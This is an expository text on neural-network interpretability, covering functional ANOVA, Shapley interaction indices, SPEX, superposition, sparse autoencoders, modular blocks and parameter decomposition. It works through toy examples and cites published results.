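### One term for each group of inputs

Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") writes a function of d inputs as a sum:

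f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

The constant f₀ is the average output. Each fᵢ is the effect of one input by itself, and each fᵢⱼ is the effect two inputs have together beyond their separate effects. Larger groups of inputs have terms too, so d inputs give 2ᵈ terms in total, or about a million for 20 inputs. The sum is only useful if most of these terms are close to zero.

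Every function has some sum of this kind, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes. We could put the whole function into the last term and set the others to zero, but that would explain nothing. The terms become unique only when a further condition stops us from moving effects between them. If the inputs are independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the others, the standard condition is that every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its inputs. This gives

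f₀ = E[f]

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

Here E[f | xᵢ] is the average output when we hold xᵢ fixed and let the other inputs vary. For a larger group, we average the output with the whole group fixed, then subtract the terms for all its smaller subsets. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Hoeffding's 1948 work. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

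### The distance network on 0 and 1

Suppose each input to the distance network is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so the mean is 0.5. The average output is still 0.5 when x1 is fixed at either value, so the term for x1 is zero. The term for x2 is zero for the same reason. The pair term is 0.5 when the inputs differ and −0.5 when they match, and it accounts for all of the variance. Someone who looked only at the single-input terms would conclude that the network ignores both inputs.

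We can also describe the same inputs by their sum, s = x1 + x2, and their difference, d = x1 − x2. The output is then |d|, which depends only on the difference, so the interaction disappears even though the network is the same. The product x1·x2 also lost its interaction in these coordinates, when the eigenvectors of the bilinear layer turned it into a difference of two squares. Changing coordinates can also introduce an interaction. The function |x1| + |x2| has no interaction, but in the new coordinates it equals the larger of |s| and |d|, which does. Whether inputs interact therefore depends on the coordinates, which is also why researchers look for better coordinates for a network's activations.

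The way a programmer stores the data can also affect the analysis. Many programs replace a category such as colour with several 0/1 inputs, one for each colour. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) warn that this leads analysts to study fictitious interactions between the new inputs.

The sum and difference also show how the separated terms can fail to be unique. With inputs of 0 and 1, s and d can each take three values, but only four of the nine combinations occur. The sum is 1 exactly when the inputs differ, so the output equals both |d| and 1 − |s − 1|, and we could attribute it entirely to either the difference or the sum. For categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues prove that the terms are unique if every combination occurs. Here, other inputs would show that the output doesn't depend on the sum alone, since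 (3, 1) and (4, 0) have the same sum but the network outputs 2 and 4.

### Uneven and correlated inputs

The terms are averages, so they depend on how often each input value occurs. If each input to the distance network is 1 with probability 0.9, the mean output falls to 0.18. The term for x1 is 0.72 when x1 is 0 and −0.08 when it is 1, because the other input is now usually 1. The single-input terms account for 78% of the variance, up from none, and the pair term accounts for the other 22%. A published list of interactions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the input distribution used to compute it.

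Correlation between inputs causes a different problem. Take the sum x1 + x2, and suppose that each input is 0 or 1 equally often but the two match 90% of the time. When x1 is 1, x2 is usually 1 too, so x1's term in the formulas above includes most of x2's effect, and vice versa. Each input's term is 0.9 or −0.9 instead of 0.5 or −0.5. The pair term at (1, 1) is then −0.8, which corrects for the double counting but wrongly suggests that the two inputs interact in the sum.

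Hooker proposed a weaker condition in 2007 that handles this case. It requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own inputs. For the plain sum, this gives the correct terms of 0.5 and −0.5 and a pair term of zero. Ferrere and colleagues work out the terms explicitly for continuous inputs, provided that no combination within the range is impossible or vanishingly rare. Terms for different inputs may still be correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the total. If x1 and x2 are always equal, no condition can recover their separate effects from the data, because 2·x1 and 2·x2 are then the same function.

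### Models with few interactions

One use of the sum is to build a model that contains only its smaller terms. A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps the constant and the single-input terms:

g(E[y]) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here y is the quantity to predict and g is a fixed function that the designer chooses to suit y. A reader can plot each fᵢ as a curve. GA2M, a 2013 version, adds functions of selected pairs of inputs, which can be viewed as heatmaps. Neural Additive Models, NODE-GAM and Neural Basis Models combine this additive form with neural networks.

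An ordinary network tends to mix interactions between inputs even when they are separate in the data. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained networks on the function x1·x2 + x3·x4, which has two separate interacting pairs. With a penalty on large weights, the first hidden layer could keep the pairs separate. In the second layer, nearly every neuron that responded to either pair mixed the two.

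Their remedy, NIT, splits the network after its first layer into 20 blocks that never exchange information, and adds up the blocks' outputs. Learned gates determine which inputs reach each block. During the first phase of training, the loss includes the penalty

max(size of the largest group − K, 0) + λ · (average group size)

where a group is the set of inputs that reach one block. The first part limits groups to K inputs, and the second favours smaller groups. Tsang and colleagues then fix the gates and train the rest of the network. On the two-pair function, NIT kept the pairs completely apart and was about as accurate as an ordinary network.

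They also tested it on real data. The table gives the prediction error for house prices and bike rentals, so lower is better. For readmission to intensive care within 30 days, it gives the probability that the model ranks a patient who returned above one who did not, so higher is better.

| Model | House prices | Bike rentals | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GAM | 0.506 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
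| GA2M | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.73 |
| NIT, groups of up to 2 | 0.448 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| NIT, groups of up to 4 | 0.43 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.445 | 0.22 | 0.771 |

Limiting groups to two inputs made predictions of house prices and readmission almost no worse. For bike rentals, it raised the error by about 40%, and allowing groups of four still left it 9% higher. NIT also matched an unrestricted network at telling pictures of cats from deer, with a score of 0.860, but it needed groups of up to 20 pixel values, which is too many to plot.

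Surprisingly, the readmission plots showed that patients with higher scores for estimated risk of death had a lower predicted chance of readmission. Tsang and colleagues confirmed that the data had the same pattern, which may be because patients who die don't return. Additive models are appealing mainly because they allow this kind of check. But Tsang and colleagues warn that training may not find the correct interactions. NIT is also trained as a new model, so its plots don't explain an existing network.

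### Measuring interactions in a finished model

The usual way to separate the effects of inputs in a trained model is to ablate them. Let ν(S) be the output when the inputs in group S keep their values and all others take a baseline value, such as zero. The Shapley value of an input, a measure from game theory, is the average change in ν when we add that input to S, taken over every order in which all the inputs could be added.

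Shapley values can hide an interaction completely. For the distance network at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), adding x1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value is zero, and so is that of x2. Shapley interaction indices instead start from the joint effect of two inputs:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = ν(T with i and j) − ν(T with i) − ν(T with j) + ν(T)

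T is a group of other inputs already present. The distance network has no other inputs, so T is empty and the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. With more inputs, the Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of Δᵢⱼ(T) over every possible T. The Banzhaf index weights every T equally. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) sets out both and extends the formula to larger groups. Another variant, the Faithful Shapley Interaction index, consists of the scores that best approximate ν using groups up to a given size, as *TT-FSI* (2026) explains.

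All of these scores depend on the baseline. At (3, 1), the distance network gives

| Baseline | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 and 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (4, 4) | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 and 2 |

The scores in every row add up to the correct output of 2, and the network outputs zero at all three baselines. But the first baseline attributes the whole output to x1, and the last attributes it to x2. The middle row matches the division that Szymanski and colleagues obtained by measuring from the nearest zero of the linear form. An analyst can instead average over many baselines drawn from data, but then the scores depend on the data, as they do in functional ANOVA.

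### Searching for interactions in language models

Exact indices require the output for all 2ⁿ groups of n inputs, so earlier methods stopped at about 20 inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter and that most of these are small. They mask parts of a prompt and write the model's output as

ν(m) = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of inputs in S that mask m keeps)

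On 0/1 inputs, only two of these coefficients are nonzero for the distance network, 0.5 for the empty group and −0.5 for the pair. They match its ANOVA terms because the two expansions are the same when each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

SPEX chooses its masks so that many coefficients collapse into each measured sum. If large coefficients are rare, many of the sums contain only one. Shifting the masks then flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which inputs belong to its group. An error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, recovers the group from the pattern. The number of model calls is about

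C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n

With Kang and colleagues' settings (C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5), 1,000 inputs take about 38,000 calls, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for an exhaustive search.

For long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs for new masks up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. In one question about 128 sentences, its most important group of three sentences was exactly the group human annotators had marked as necessary.

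Another example used a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, got it wrong 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is good evidence for the interaction because they tested it on the original model, but it is a single, selected case.

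SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of calls to about a tenth. It queries the model on random masks, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's answers, and extracts the coefficients from the trees. In tests on 60 to 512 inputs, about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

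The method relies on a hierarchy in which important groups of inputs contain smaller important groups. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning. The distance network on 0 and 1 lacks this hierarchy, because its two inputs matter only as a pair. A decision tree picks one input at a time, so its first split on either input would gain nothing. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do badly when important groups lack important subgroups.

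Thies and colleagues also use trees, but calculate the indices from them faster and can correct for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it works with more than 1,000 inputs. The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 inputs and can make the estimates worse with more. Many of the models for tabular data were tree ensembles, which may favour the method, but Thies and colleagues found that it kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

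Random masking makes the inputs independent, which avoids the problem of correlated words. But a random mask hides about half the text, so the scores describe how the model responds to fragments that it would rarely be given in use. High accuracy on new masks doesn't show that the scores apply to complete texts, because the test texts are also missing about half their words.

### Inputs and internal parts

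Butler and colleagues say that ProxySPEX finds which combinations of inputs matter, and leave how the model computes with them to mechanistic interpretability. They also applied the search to a model's internal parts, treating the attention heads of a Llama model as the inputs, three layers (96 heads) at a time. They switched off random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. Heads in the early layers contributed mostly separately, while interactions mattered more in the later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. These results help with choosing which heads to remove, but they don't explain what any head computes.

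An analysis of the original inputs can't identify a network's parts. The network 2 · ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2 gives the same output as the distance network for every input, but uses one ReLU neuron instead of two. Every ANOVA term, Shapley value and interaction index is the same for both networks, so we can only tell them apart by looking at their activations or weights.

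## Separating activations into features

A researcher can use activations to distinguish two networks that give identical outputs, but still has to divide the activations into parts. Neurons are the obvious parts, and they work well in the distance network, where one neuron is active when x1 is greater and the other when x2 is greater. They usually don't work well in language models, where one neuron can be active for unrelated kinds of text. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that one neuron in a small language model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. In an older image classifier, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

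Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. We learn little about the input from knowing that such a neuron is active, and ablating it may disturb several unrelated abilities.

In some parts of a network, the individual numbers in an activation vector have no special meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings. As with the hidden states in MIPS, we can multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and adjust the next layer's weights to cancel the change. MLP neurons are different because the activation function acts on each one separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. For example, some neurons in image classifiers detect curves.

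Elhage and colleagues therefore look for features among all directions in activation space:

activation = f₁·w₁ + f₂·w₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input, and wᵢ is its direction. If there were no more features than dimensions, the directions could all be perpendicular, and we could read each feature without any effect from the others. Superposition occurs when there are more features than dimensions.

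### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two activations and has to store three features. We can give them vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's vector and applying ReLU. The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two.

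| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the layer recovers the feature exactly. When two are active at equal strength, the layer recovers both at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, its reading is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none are active.

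Different reading weights wouldn't solve this, because no single weighted sum followed by ReLU can give the right strength for a feature on its own and for every pair. A slower method could find the right strengths, since (0.5, 0.866) is the sum of features 1 and 2 at full strength and no other pair with positive strengths produces it. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, is based on searching for the few components that fit a measurement. Elhage and colleagues cite it as a reason to think superposition is possible.

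Separating the three features depends on how often they occur together. If each is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 2.8% of inputs. If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active on 50%.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes such an arrangement by its interference matrix, which lists the dot products of all pairs of feature vectors. In our example, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. A simple measure of crowding is the sum of the squares of all the weights divided by the number of dimensions, which here is 3/2, or 1.5 features per dimension. Larger layers can fit far more, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

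### When training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x through a narrow layer and recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss weighted each feature's squared error by its importance. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest when every feature was always active (S = 0). At S = 0.8 it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At S = 0.9 it stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It calls the case where some features are lost "partial representation" and the case where all survive "full representation".

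The same network without ReLU never did this. To see why, take inputs with one active feature at strength 1. The loss is then

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum falls when the network represents a feature, and the right-hand sum is the cost of interference. ReLU turns a negative overlap into zero, so it costs nothing here. Without ReLU, negative overlaps cost as much as positive ones, and storing an extra feature is never worthwhile.

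In the pentagon, neighbouring vectors have a positive overlap of 0.31 times their squared length. A negative bias can cancel the interference this causes. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature at strength 1 reads exactly 1 and its neighbours read 0. But a feature at strength 0.5 reads only 0.28, because the bias that cancels interference also makes weaker features read too low.

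Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks could compute absolute values, as the distance network does, while their inputs were in superposition. They hypothesise that a real network may approximately simulate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Their experiments show that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but the features were invented and the models very small. They say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Sharkey and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true of language models or only a useful way to think about them.

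### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, older methods can't find them all. Principal component analysis, for example, finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, so it can't return more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can. In the version that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

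x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

As in a transcoder, z holds the strengths of the features, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

Here the penalty for active features is λ times the sum of their strengths. Nobody tells the program which features to look for.

In the 120-degree example, an autoencoder could use our three vectors as the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, with all biases at zero. It would reproduce every activation that came from a single feature. When features 1 and 2 were active together, it would output only half of the true activation, even though its dictionary was right.

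The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If one feature has a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z. Their method, TopK, also lets the user set the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ by trial and error.

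Anyone training a sparse autoencoder has to choose the dictionary size, the number of active features and the layer to train it on. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small. They expected layers near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

Large dictionaries tend to contain many dead features, which stop activating during training. An earlier autoencoder with 34 million features had only 12 million live ones, and in some of Gao and colleagues' tests 90% were dead. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict what the live ones miss.

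### What larger dictionaries achieved

In 2023, Anthropic split the activations of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science.

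A year later Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Their tests on smaller dictionaries had shown that the error falls predictably as the dictionary grows. But the formula that best fits their GPT-4 results includes a part that depends only on the number of active features k:

remaining error = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 · ln k)

On this scale, always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1. With 32 active features, about 0.20 of error remains however large the dictionary is. Increasing the dictionary from one million features to 16 million lowers the total error from about 0.36 to about 0.30. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary could compress. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

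When the largest autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the activations of a single layer, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. This 2024 result is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to explain a whole model this way, since it involved only one layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar problem in GPT-2 small, where performance fell by 40% with an autoencoder trained on general text and by 10% with one trained on the task itself. They also report that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the reconstruction error. Random noise couldn't be predicted this way, so the autoencoders seem to miss something systematic.

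Still, the dictionaries contained many features that people had expected. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text, and for each task looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries generally did better, and the features predicted the answers better than individual numbers in the residual stream did.

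### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrow features often replace one broad one. This is called feature splitting, and it raises the question of which dictionary, if any, lists the network's own features.

The loss can cause features to split or merge. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog-like" as two perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the word "dog" produces their sum. An autoencoder with both vectors in its dictionary reproduces the activation with two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a single vector for "dog", pointing halfway between them, needs one feature at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reproduce the activation exactly, so training favours the dictionary with the lower penalty if there is room for the "dog" vector. With enough room, training will also favour separate features for cats and horses.

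If the general "animal" feature stays in the dictionary, it may stop activating for dogs, because the "dog" feature already includes the "animal" part of the activation. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who looked at the texts that activate "animal" most would see only animals and might not notice that dogs were missing. In this example, the model represents "animal" the same way for dogs as for other animals, and the gap comes entirely from the autoencoder.

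Anthropic views splitting more favourably, comparing dictionary size to a knob for adjusting resolution, with larger dictionaries showing finer detail. On this view, a broad feature and the narrower ones that replace it can both be accurate. This is a good reply if the aim is to describe activations, but it is less convincing if the aim is to count the network's parts or find the unit on which its weights operate, because then it matters whether the model has one mechanism for "animal" or a separate one for each species.

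The training text also changes the dictionary, as the example of refusal features showed. Sharkey and colleagues consider this dependence undesirable in a method that people hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation. It doesn't make the features arbitrary, though. Anthropic found largely the same features in different models, which would be surprising if they depended only on accidents of training.

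### Comparing features with the network's own neurons

An MLP already writes its output as a sum of vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, which is the same form as a sparse autoencoder's output. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) therefore tested both neurons and autoencoder features with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, on five language models. The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights.

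| Parts tested | Finding known properties | Predictability from a short label | Separating correlated properties | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.170 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.104 | 0.025 |
| MLP neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.041 | 0.000 |
| The 10 most active MLP neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Neurons in an untrained model | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

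Higher scores are better, except for absorption. Autoencoders did better at separating properties that often occur together, such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found those scores unstable. On most other tests, the differences between methods were smaller than the variation between test settings.

In the bottom row, the neurons of an untrained model, whose weights are random, still scored 0.798 for finding known properties and 0.679 for predictability from a label. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Every occurrence of the same word starts from the same embedding, and random layers tend to keep similar inputs similar, so a feature can respond reliably to a word or a digit without any learning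 by the model.

Readable features are weak evidence that a researcher has found something the network learned. A sensible precaution is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference between the two results as evidence.

Ye and colleagues also had one of their team inspect 50 parts from each method without knowing which method each part came from. The annotator found a clear pattern in 15 of the autoencoder's parts, 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons when only the ten most active counted, and 27 of the transcoder's parts. Many of the transcoder's extra successes were superficial, such as responding to a particular word. One annotator and 50 examples per method can't settle much, but the result contrasts sharply with Anthropic's 2023 evaluation, which used a much smaller model.

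The comparison is less damaging to autoencoders than the paper's title suggests. Keeping only the ten most active neurons made their labels almost as good as the autoencoder's, but those ten accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder. Using all the neurons reproduces the output exactly, but leaves thousands to consider for each token. So the neurons can nearly match the autoencoder for readability or beat it for accuracy, but these results don't show that they can do both at once.

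Ye and colleagues also matched each transcoder feature with the neuron whose output vector was most similar. Only 3.2% of the 16,384 features had a close match, and 66% had no similar neuron. They say the transcoder may have broken neurons down into simpler features, or may have learned features that the MLP doesn't have, and that they can't tell which from their analysis. If superposition is real, we should expect few matches, because the dictionary is meant to find directions other than the neurons.

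### Simple probes and the case for dictionaries

Someone who wants to detect one known concept can train a probe directly on the activations. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which autoencoder features had no clear advantage over such probes and sometimes did worse. They also cite a study in which simpler methods were better than these features at steering a model's behaviour. A probe can use everything in the activation, whereas a classifier built on features loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The concept may also have no feature of its own. Sharkey and colleagues say that, more often than not, a useful concept has no small set of features that represents it.

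A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what someone has thought to look for. Autoencoders need no labels, and the features they find are sometimes better than existing labels. Sharkey and colleagues mention one feature that was more accurate than the official labels in a standard test of whether sentences are grammatical.

Defenders can also point to interventions. Anthropic changed what a small model wrote by artificially activating features, and Hanna and Ameisen made Qwen models choose "an" by strengthening features for a later noun. These interventions show that particular directions affect the output, which label scores alone can't show. That is enough for many uses, but another dictionary might contain different directions that work equally well.

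The disagreement is partly about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define it as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still no satisfying formal definition, but that confused concepts can be useful in practice. Some researchers continued to use dictionaries in 2026, especially transcoders for attribution graphs, while others divided networks in different ways.

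### Separating activations into larger blocks

A dictionary can contain millions of features, and a list of them doesn't explain how they are arranged or which ones work together. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a much coarser division. They multiply a layer's activation h by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks:

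Qh = [block for function A, block for function B, everything else]

The matrix can be one of three kinds. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds if each function has its own neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activations. An invertible matrix can stretch and skew them too, within limits.

An example with two neurons shows how reordering, rotation and general invertible matrices differ. Suppose function A uses a number a, function B uses a number b, and the neurons hold a + b and a − b. Reordering the neurons doesn't separate a from b, but rotating by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. If the neurons instead hold a + b and b, no rotation separates the two numbers, but an invertible matrix can, by subtracting the second neuron's value from the first's.

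Saha and colleagues tested these blocks by ablation in recurrent networks with 256 neurons. In one task, a network saw noisy evidence about motion and colour and received a signal telling it which to report. It was right 87% of the time. Setting the motion block to zero lowered accuracy on motion to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, and accuracy on colour to 84%. Setting the colour block to zero lowered colour to 56% and motion to 85%. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, and Saha and colleagues measure it with the index

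DDI = max(smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop, 0)

For these averages, the intended drops are 0.36 and 0.31 and the unintended drops are 0.04 and 0.03, so the index is about 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27. Only invertible matrices achieved this score, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

One direction best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another best predicted colour. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance, but removing either one lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A probe that predicts a property from one direction therefore doesn't show that the network depends on that direction.

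For image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained the blocks on pairs of examples. They applied 800 painting styles to 800 photographs, so pairs could share a scene or a style. For language, they paired sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical form. They checked whether an example's nearest neighbours in each block shared the property that block was meant to capture. The ratios in the table divide one block's success at finding matches by the other's, so 1 means no separation. The advantages show how far one block's success falls below the other's, as a fraction of the other's, so 0 means no separation.

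| Model and measure | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, two unrelated tasks: DDI | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Swin Base, an image model: style ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin Base: content ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Pythia 410M, a language model: syntax advantage | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M: meaning advantage | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The recurrent network in the table used tanh, a smooth activation function. Because few neurons in such networks specialise, earlier researchers had concluded that the networks lack modules. In networks with softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, the neurons themselves already gave an index of 0.59.

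A flexible enough matrix might create a separation that isn't in the network, so Saha and colleagues tested for this. In the motion and colour networks, random matrices that stretched the activations by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. Shuffling the style and content labels brought the image model's ratios close to 1. Tasks that share most of their computation didn't separate either, with an index of at most 0.05. These controls make it unlikely that the method finds blocks whether or not they exist.

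The evidence is stronger for the recurrent networks than for the image and language models, where Saha and colleagues didn't ablate the blocks. Finding similar examples shows that a block contains information about style or syntax, but not that the model uses that information separately. Some of the matrices for images stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, so a tiny difference in the original activations could dominate the comparison. The method also failed on the ResNet family of image models, where both ratios stayed close to 1.

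Removing the third block from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%. Some of what the tasks need is therefore shared or duplicated, which a division into two functions doesn't explain.

### Finding groups without labels

Saha and colleagues must name two functions and supply examples of each before they can look for blocks. Methods that need no such labels include principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of patterns without negative entries. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers no longer rely mainly on these methods for language models, partly because activations in superposition may contain more features than the methods can return.

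Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, group neurons by their effects instead. An active neuron may have no influence on the output, or may lower it, and its activation alone doesn't reveal which. A simple measure of its contribution to an output y is

contribution = activation × ∂y/∂(activation)

A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the derivative, so a neuron with an activation of 5 contributes −10 if the derivative is −2 and nothing if it is zero. Melander and colleagues use a version of this measure that averages derivatives over ten steps. They calculated how much the channels in ResNet-50 (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) contributed to the highest-scoring class for each of 50,000 images, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. Each entry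 in the autoencoder's dictionary, which they call a mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

The contribution modes matched image classes better than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoder was trained without class labels. In one example, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on the others. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes were more reliable than activation modes for identifying the channels that mattered. Melander and colleagues still needed class labels to tell what each mode was for and to choose which ones to test.

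## Separating weights into components

Features, blocks and contribution modes all come from activations, which change with every input. The weights that produce the activations stay the same, and parameter decomposition divides these instead. It rewrites them as a sum of simple components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input:

W = C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + …

Separating weights into components, unlike using a transcoder, leaves the network's nonlinear parts as they are, and any selection of components adds up to weights that the original network could have had. The researcher therefore doesn't have to guess in advance what form the computation takes.

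### The distance network in two components

The first weight matrix of the distance network has two rows, (1, −1) for the first neuron and (−1, 1) for the second. We can write it as A + B, where A keeps the first row and has zeros in the second, and B does the reverse.

At (3, 1), A gives the first neuron an input of 2, and B gives the second neuron an input of −2, which ReLU turns into 0. If we delete or halve B, the second neuron still outputs 0, so the network's output stays at 2. At (1, 3), we can delete A but not B. For any input, the network needs at most one of the two components.

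This split was easy to find because each row belongs to one neuron. In a language model, a mechanism may involve many neurons, several attention heads or more than one layer, so researchers have to search for the components by training.

### From attributions to random masks

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They put all of a network's weights into one long list and look for components, each a list of the same length, that add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible on each input, and each component should be simple. A simple component touches few layers and has low rank in each, which means that it reads and writes few directions.

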